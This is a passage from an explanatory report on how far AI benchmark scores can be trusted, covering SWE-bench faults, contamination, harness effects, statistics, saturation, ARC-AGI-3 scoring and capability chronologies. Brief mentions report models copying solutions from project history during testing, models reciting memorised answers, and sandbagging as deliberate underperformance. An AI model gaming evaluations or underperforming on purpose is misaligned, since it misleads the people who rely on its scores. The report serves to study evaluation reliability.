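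These faults lower scores. If all 82 tasks were impossible, the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be about 84%, and 80.9% would be close to that limit. The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because a model kept failing them. The 82 tasks are about 16% of all 500, which is still more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 could solve, where the more likely fault is a test so lenient that a bad repair passes.

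OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks from the benchmark, done with help from Claude. The most common fault was lenient tests. One task required that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. Another task's tests were copied from a buggy version of the project, so a correct program would fail them.

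OpenAI reached a similar view in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher who checked their work judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

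Overly strict tests and vague instructions in SWE-bench Pro lower scores, while overly lenient tests raise them. The best model passed 587 of the 731 tasks (80.3%). Even if only 200 tasks are broken, that leaves 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks.

In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review of its own benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Scores rose for every model on the new version, so the errors had made models look worse than they were. If every faulty problem had a wrong official answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version.

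Errors in a benchmark's answer key tend to produce questions that every strong model gets "wrong", especially if the models give the same answer, and scores that stall well below 100%. Lenient tests are harder to spot because they count wrong answers as correct, so someone has to read the passing answers to find them. Both companies had an interest in the results, but they were also admitting defects in benchmarks they had built or recommended, which makes the findings easier to believe.

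### Whether the model has seen the questions

The original repairs for SWE-bench tasks and the projects' release notes are public. OpenAI first noticed a problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the bug report didn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software. Such knowledge is useful to a programmer, but the score was supposed to measure skill at repairing unfamiliar code.

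OpenAI then used GPT-5 to try to get the answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task. It also had the correct repair, so another model checked that its messages didn't reveal too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks. When given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced the problem and the repair, including the line numbers.

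OpenAI gives examples of this but no count, so readers can't subtract the effect from a model's score. The 31 near-impossible tasks give some idea of its possible size. They are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months. Memory could therefore have produced that gain, though this doesn't prove that it did.

Verbatim recall is the clearest sign of contamination. Other signs are that a model does suspiciously well on questions that lack the information needed to answer them, or much worse on new questions of the same difficulty. Failing to make a model recite the answers is weaker evidence that it hasn't seen them, since a different prompt might still bring them out. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, who reviewed 445 papers, calls contamination "basically inevitable" even when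 nobody trains on test questions deliberately, because training datasets are too large to clean thoroughly.

Private questions are safer, but OpenAI's access to part of FrontierMath shows that they are not a complete solution, even though Epoch AI has published only 12 of the benchmark's 338 questions. Another option is to keep writing new questions from recent material, although this makes scores from different months harder to compare.

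### How the test was run and what it cost

On FrontierMath, models may run programs while they work and may use up to a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They must submit an answer when they reach 660,000 tokens. The same model may score much higher if a developer allows ten times as much computing, or runs it many times and picks the most common answer.

OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. In a comment on the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an evaluator reported that o3-mini scored 11% on its high setting when Epoch AI ran it. He did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher figures and doubted that the public could get such performance from the model. If someone had compared the 25% with Epoch AI's score for another company's model, the difference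 would have reflected computing budgets as much as the models themselves.

The harness can matter just as much, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. When Epoch AI changed its harness and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores improved significantly, so it retested the main models and left the older results out of its default chart. Some other differences between evaluators have little effect on scores. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because 16 don't run reliably on its computers, and it calculates that leaving out the same tasks on the public leaderboard would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

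Evaluators also have to prevent cheating during the test, because a model that never saw the answer in training can still look it up. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human-written fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the history.

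Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why a longer test doesn't remove these effects. They write a model's score on question *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's real ability on that question. The other terms are the effects of the question's wording (*x*), the model's settings (*h*) and the surrounding context, such as the prompt (*c*), plus a random error ε. The random errors tend to cancel out over many questions. But the settings and the prompt are usually the same throughout a test, so if they cost the model five points on average, ten thousand questions will only measure the wrong number more precisely.

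A score should come with its harness, prompt, number of attempts and cost. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for one high score on ARC-AGI. It also warns of sandbagging, in which a model is made to underperform on purpose, so a low score can be misleading too. If two evaluators report very different scores for the same model, their testing methods are the first thing to compare.

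### Which people the model is compared with

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which teams of people attempted a small part of the benchmark. The average team scored 19%, and the teams combined scored 35%, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22% on the same problems, which could truthfully have been reported in a headline as either beating the average team or doing worse than all the teams combined.

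The problems weren't representative of the whole benchmark, and Epoch AI's analyst guessed that a fair human baseline for all of FrontierMath would be between 30% and 50%. This uncertainty mattered a great deal for o4-mini, but it matters much less for recent models such as Fable 5, whose 87% on Tiers 1–3 is far above that range.

The right human baseline depends on the definition of AGI. Someone who defines AGI by comparison with ordinary adults would need a sample of ordinary adults, nearly all of whom would score zero on FrontierMath. Even a weak model could look superhuman against that baseline, but the result wouldn't show whether it can do what ordinary adults find easy. A claim of "human level" is suspect if it doesn't give the number of people tested, their qualifications, their time limit and the tools they could use. It is also suspect if comparing the model with a different but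 equally reasonable group would reverse the conclusion.

### How large the statistical error is

Suppose the 41 private problems are a random sample from a very large collection of similar ones. Fable 5 might have been lucky in which problems it got. The usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a score *s* on *n* questions is

SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) = √(0.878 × 0.122/41) ≈ 0.051

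or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 78% to 98%. This formula works badly for small tests with scores near 100%. A model that solved all 41 problems would have a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail. Statisticians usually prefer the Wilson interval:

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

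For Fable 5 this gives a range of 74% to 95%, so the score is consistent with a model that would solve anywhere from three quarters to nearly all such problems in the long run.

A small lead on a small test is weak evidence that one model is better. Suppose a rival solved 33 of the same 41 problems, and Fable 5 solved those 33 and three more, a lead of 7 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, the three problems on which they differed would still all favour the same model one time in four. It would take six such problems, a gap of almost 15 points, to bring that chance below 5%.

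Larger tests have smaller margins of error. A score of 80.9% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a margin of about 3.4 points either way. The six-point gain over six months is slightly more than chance would normally produce, so contamination is a more likely explanation than luck.

A confidence interval only allows for random variation, so it does not reflect errors from a wrong answer key or a leaked question, which can move the score by more than the interval's width. A model that answers differently each time also needs repeated runs to show how much its score varies. Since only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, readers will often have to calculate the interval themselves. For a simple percentage, they need only the score and the number of questions.

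### When a benchmark stops separating models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the best models are all stuck at 30%, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant instead, because a new kind of model might pull ahead. Reaching the human level doesn't count as saturation, since models can still differ above it.

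They measure saturation with an index based on the best score *s*₁ and the fifth best *s*₅:

S = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE)²)

Here SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more "high" saturation and 0.9 or more "very high". When they calculate SE, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

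This choice has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-question test and the fifth best scores 86%. The index is 0.84 (high saturation) when calculated with the square root of 500, but 0.02 (low saturation) when calculated with all 500 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues applied both methods to their 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated changed little.

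*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that, with the square root, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The proportion with high or very high saturation was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, a modest difference for so few benchmarks. All 60 test only text, and most were chosen because AI companies use them often. "About half" is therefore a reasonable description of how many benchmarks in company announcements are highly saturated, if one accepts the formula.

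Akhtar and colleagues also found that expert-written benchmarks took longer to saturate and that keeping the test questions private made little difference. The evidence for the second finding is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Saturation doesn't make a benchmark's earlier scores wrong. If the benchmark was valid, saturation may simply mean that models can now do the task. But flat scores on a saturated benchmark are not evidence that AI has stopped improving. Fable 5 left only five Tier 4 problems unsolved, so later models could solve at most five more.

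### What a flawed test can still show

Critics have shown that many benchmark scores are inaccurate, but inaccurate scores can still be useful for comparing models. When Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath, scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed similar. This would make sense if the errors had lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

This defence is weaker near the top of the scale. Once the best models can solve nearly all the sound questions, most of the questions they still miss are faulty, and the ranking may depend on which model guessed or memorised a missing detail. Contamination can also help one company's model more than another's. Old, error-ridden benchmarks are therefore better for comparing models of very different ability than for choosing between two leading ones.

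A flawed test can also be good evidence that models are improving. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they can account for at most 30 of those points, which leaves at least 27 from sound tasks. Some of the 27 may come from copied solutions, but only a lot of copying would explain them all. The audit casts much more doubt on any estimate of how fast models are improving than on the claim that they are improving.

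Eriksson and colleagues sorted the complaints about benchmarks in about 110 studies into nine groups. They searched specifically for studies about shortcomings, starting with the paper by Raji and colleagues and following its citations, so their review is a good guide to what can go wrong but weak evidence of how often it does. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

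Agreement among many tests provides further evidence. One benchmark may have leaked and another may have bad answers, but if the same model does best on twenty benchmarks with different faults, it is probably better at something. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same ability. This supports combining many benchmarks into one index, but it also means that the labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" may not refer to separate abilities.

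The agreement also has less interesting explanations. Some benchmarks in the study agreed more because they shared a format than because they were meant to measure the same thing. The open models also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and most of the large models will outscore the small ones on almost any hard test. Agreement on how the five best models rank would be harder to find but more informative.

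Evidence from outside the benchmarks avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit using AI. Still, research problems don't come with a stored answer as benchmark questions do, and mathematicians have little reason to credit a model that didn't help.

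## ARC-AGI as an example of a test built to signal general intelligence

Most benchmarks test a particular skill, such as repairing code, and leave readers to judge what the results imply about general ability. The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test general ability more directly. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it to any level by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed.

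If two people become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after three hands and the other after three thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided that she hadn't already played something similar. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A brilliant historian, for example, might be slow to pick up card games.

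### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with his definition, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few example grids before and after a change, such as removing everything except the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and what symmetry looks like. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

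ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the series, reports in its launch paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games, kept 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models and reserved another 55 for a competition. The hidden games are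 harder than the public ones and deliberately different.

### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

The first two versions count correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 also counts the actions a player takes to finish each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model's score on a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to its own. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Blind trial and error therefore earns very little credit. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning doesn't lower the score. In official runs, ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the human number of actions, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

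At launch, the score for each level could not exceed 100%. ARC Prize raised the cap to 115% in April 2026 so that a poor score on one level would not keep an otherwise excellent player below full marks. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper would allow 132%, but the cap is 115% in both the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on every level. Model A wins the whole game but takes 20 actions per level, which gives it 25%. Model B matches the human on the first three levels but never finishes the fourth. It still scores higher, with (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

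These rules make the percentages impossible to compare with those from earlier versions. A score of 50% on ARC-AGI-2 means a model solved half the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, a model could win every game and still score 50% if it took 1.4 times as many actions as the human baseline.

### Who the humans are

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they won. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the second-best player set the baseline at launch. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player among those who completed each level. If four people finished a level, the third fastest sets the baseline.

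The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people beat each one, not that a typical person can beat them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten testers who played r11l won, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. These figures don't support Alberto's statement in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans "reliably score >90%".

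On LessWrong, momom2 argued in *momom2's Shortform* that the designers had chosen measures that guaranteed high human scores and low AI scores. This is a fair criticism of the launch headline, which compared "100%" for humans with "below 1%" for AI. The first number is the share of games that somebody beat, while the second measures efficiency. An average tester would score well below 100% under the rules used for AI. But the squared penalty can't explain why the models did so badly. Every completed level earns at least 4%, so a model that scored 0.5% overall completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight.

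The human baselines for the older versions have similar weaknesses. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, another LessWrong post, explains that ARC-AGI-2 puzzles qualified if two people could solve them in two attempts or fewer. It also cites an independent study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 64% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles.

### The record

| Version | Date | Score | System | Source of the score |
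|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | about 20% | Contest winner | Kaggle contest |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | 53.5% | Contest entry | ARC Prize contest |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | 97.5% | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | Best frontier model | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% | Best frontier model | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95.0% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own table |
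| ARC-AGI-2 | 17 November 2026 | 95.8% | GPT-6.2 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, rescored in April | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | ARC Prize |

The best entry in the 2025 contest scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Entries had to run without commercial models, so their scores aren't a fair guide to what the most capable models can do.

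ARC Prize tests commercial models on hidden tasks and has appointed a panel of academics to audit the process. Five AI companies sponsor the development of ARC-AGI-3, which is a possible conflict of interest, although the companies are also rivals.

Later ARC-AGI-3 scores are at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's results page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November and GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on 17 November. The page gives one score per model and lists no harness, so these scores may not be comparable with the series that ends at 62.7%.

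Even the earlier scores in that series are not perfectly comparable. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Opus 4.6 by 0.37% to 0.25% under the launch rules, but Opus 4.6 led under the April rules. ARC Prize also changed the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information from one turn to the next, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported a score of 1.5%. Changes like these could easily reorder models that score around 1%, but they are unlikely to account for much of a rise to 30%.

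### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same 55 hidden games. The difference lies in what the model could remember between moves.

Before each move, Astra produces a long stretch of private reasoning. The Standard harness discards this reasoning and keeps only the notes that the model writes in its reply. If Astra works out on turn 12 that touching a blue block opens a door but doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again on turn 13. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's service, one that keeps the private reasoning from turn to turn and another, called compaction, that condenses old material when the conversation grows too long.

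ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. The adapter was also cheaper, because the model could reuse earlier work. In the standard harness, turning reasoning off gave a better score than setting it to low, possibly because the model then reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

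Astra's 62.7% score is the right one to compare with those of other companies' models, such as Opus 5's 30.16%, because both models had the same minimal interface. The 99.9% score better shows whether Astra can learn these games in a setup available to customers. It is also arguably fairer to compare with human scores, since the human testers kept their memories between moves. ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness.

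Confusing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) called Sol's low score puzzling because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematics problem, and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI measured a score of 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but the title refers to a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

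In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to a harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He said that settings a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its customers are acceptable if the tester reports them along with the cost. By that rule, the Provider Adapter result is legitimate.

Chollet's distinction goes back to an experiment before the launch. Researchers at Duke University built a harness when they had access to only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. On a version of another public game, tr87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this clear evidence that a custom harness's gains on known games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The Decoder described tr87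 as the known game.

But tr87 isn't among the three games that the paper names, so the harness apparently did help on at least one game its builders hadn't seen. Difficulty could also explain some of the contrast, since half the human testers beat tr87 and only a seventh beat bp35. The experiment shows that an impressive result with a custom harness on one game is a poor predictor of the result on another. It also shows that the model could read the grid and give valid commands, so something else caused its scores of zero.

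### Whether the rise was progress toward AGI

At launch, the foundation said its official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models were to human-level general intelligence. If so, a rapid rise in scores should indicate real progress toward AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper added the condition that the models must not have been specially prepared for the test. This follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence, under which the score of a model that had practiced on similar games would measure skill gained through practice.

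The older versions had probably already failed to meet that condition. Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The foundation concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. It suspects that companies have trained models, intentionally or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles.

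Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model that the company trained from scratch on ARC data. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Training and testing took little more than four hours on one chip. The model has no broad knowledge, so a score of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 cannot by itself be evidence of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule that it can reuse in closely related tasks.

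The evidence about special preparation for ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and hasn't explained its gain on the test. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the gain to better reasoning, and both explanations could be true.

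OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the result as a major advance and quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He based this on Astra, in the adapter, beating the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline represents the typical player who completed the level, who is harder to beat than the typical person.

However, OpenAI's July complaint makes the rise look less sudden. If the standard harness had kept earlier models from showing what they could do, some of the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from removing that limit.

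ARC Prize called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules, clear goals and a small set of possible actions, unlike most problems outside a laboratory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the more general criticism that tests in this family may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. That aptitude may not carry over to other kinds of work.

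The condition about preparation remains untested, since nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. The scores up to 62.7% still show a large improvement at learning small, unfamiliar games, because ARC Prize kept the test games hidden and the interface nearly constant. They are only moderate evidence of better learning in general, and the results on Witness weaken that evidence. The rise does not show how far away AGI is, because nobody knows how much of general intelligence these games cover.

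### What a test that falls within months can still show

In April 2026 ARC Prize wrote that AI did not yet match human learning and called its human data "the receipt". In September it declined to say that a near-perfect score meant AGI. These positions are consistent. If an AGI must be able to learn whatever people can, then failing games that untrained people can win is strong evidence that a system isn't one. Winning them removes that evidence but doesn't show that the system has the other abilities an AGI would need. Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were therefore more informative about AGI than high ones, as long as the harness didn't cause them.

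Past scores on a test that models now do well on can also help to date a change in what models can do. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years as models grew larger, then rose sharply when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation says its benchmark was the only one at the time to identify this change precisely. The foundation has an interest in promoting its own test, but the 2024 jump in scores did come before reasoning models became widely used for programming.

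The speed at which models saturated ARC-AGI-3 is harder to interpret. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto extended the line on the chart and suggested that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. He was right, even though the best score at the time was still below 10%. ARC Prize found that frontier models tended either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people. Scores can therefore climb very quickly when a model starts to understand many games at once, even if its underlying ability has not grown equally fast.

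ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models from stronger ones. On ARC Prize's list for November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. Skill at the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 evidently isn't enough for the games in ARC-AGI-3.

Cost can distinguish leading models whose scores have converged. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results across the series, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they won.

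## Compiling a dated record of model releases

Leading models went from below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly full marks in about seven months, so a single benchmark can't track AI progress for long. To follow progress over several years, people compile a capability chronology, which is a dated record of model releases, test results and related events. Two careful people can compile different chronologies from the same news.

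OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2020–2026), a list that AI consultant Alan Thompson keeps by hand, uses the announcement date, while Epoch AI uses the release date. Epoch AI's table ranks models by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks. OpenAI's earlier model o1, released on 17 December 2024, led that table for just over three months, the second-longest lead since early 2023. If Epoch AI had used announcement dates, o3 would have ended o1's lead within two weeks, assuming that the o3 announced in December was as good as the one released in April.

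### Rules to set in advance

A compiler should decide which models qualify before looking at how well they did. Otherwise, the compiler may add every surprising success and forget the disappointments. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out such a rule for a database of more than 3,500 models. Reliable documents must show that the model exists, it must learn from data, and somebody must have trained it. Epoch AI then marks a model as notable if it meets any of several conditions, such as more than 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, or the best performance on a recognised benchmark. Staff can also add models they judge equally notable.

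The rule should also cover negative results. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that models that played a complex board game over and over showed little sign of learning from experience. That finding belongs in a chronology as much as a new record does, but companies are unlikely to publicize it.

A model can have four dates: when the developer finished training it, announced it, gave it to selected users, and released it to everyone. The end of training is closest to when the model's abilities first existed, but outsiders seldom know that date. The general release date is easier to check because anyone can test the model from then on. A record can include all four dates, but any calculation should use only one kind.

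In Epoch AI's *Records*, the "publication date" may be the date of publication, announcement or release. If Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. This imprecision matters little in a chart covering seventy years, but it could obscure the order of releases on the ECI, where the lead changed four times in the second half of 2025. For the ECI, Epoch AI keeps each version's release date in a separate column.

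The scores in one series should come from the same source. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only favorable results, so it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. The record should list the test version and harness for each score. Thompson's entry for GPT-6 Astra gives 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness, so readers can't tell that the score shouldn't be grouped with standard-harness scores.

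Finally, a compiler needs to keep a log of corrections and record which edition each score comes from. Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 153.99 in an earlier edition and 153.06 in the edition of 1 September 2026.

The rules can also change. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an older version of the documentation, set the citation threshold for a notable model at 1,000. The current documentation gives 5,000, but the main page for the dataset still gives 1,000. These two sources also differ on whether a "frontier" model is among the top five or the top ten by training computation, and neither definition uses test scores. None of the three entries in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, from 2024 and 2025, mentions the citation threshold. Someone who compared an old count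 of notable models with a new one could mistake the effect of the stricter rule for a slowdown.

| | Epoch AI | Thompson |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Written criteria, plus staff discretion | His own judgement |
| Dates | Usually to the day | To the month, often of the announcement |
| Score | ECI, with a 90% interval for most models | One percentage, with no interval |
| Coverage of the score | Language models | Language models, robots and artificial senses |
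| Corrections | Re-estimates the index; logs changes to the documentation | Occasional notes in the entries |

Epoch AI's data are much better for measuring change, but Thompson covers robots, which the index leaves out. Both lists are least reliable for the latest months. Epoch AI tries to add major models within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months, so counts of recent releases usually rise later.

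### What a record of new leaders shows

The simplest inclusion rule is to list every model that had the best score when it came out. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on the ECI had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. Epoch AI's September table gives the same count up to June 2026 and a median of 48 days.

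| Released | New leader | Company | ECI | Margin | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | – | 352 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 0.32 | 40 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 1.10 | 34 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 1.19 | 38 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.20 | 84 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 6.64 | 96 |
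| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 6.03 | 104 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.63 | 1.96 | 16 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 2.43 | 55 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 0.45 | 58 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.49 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 0.29 | 42 |
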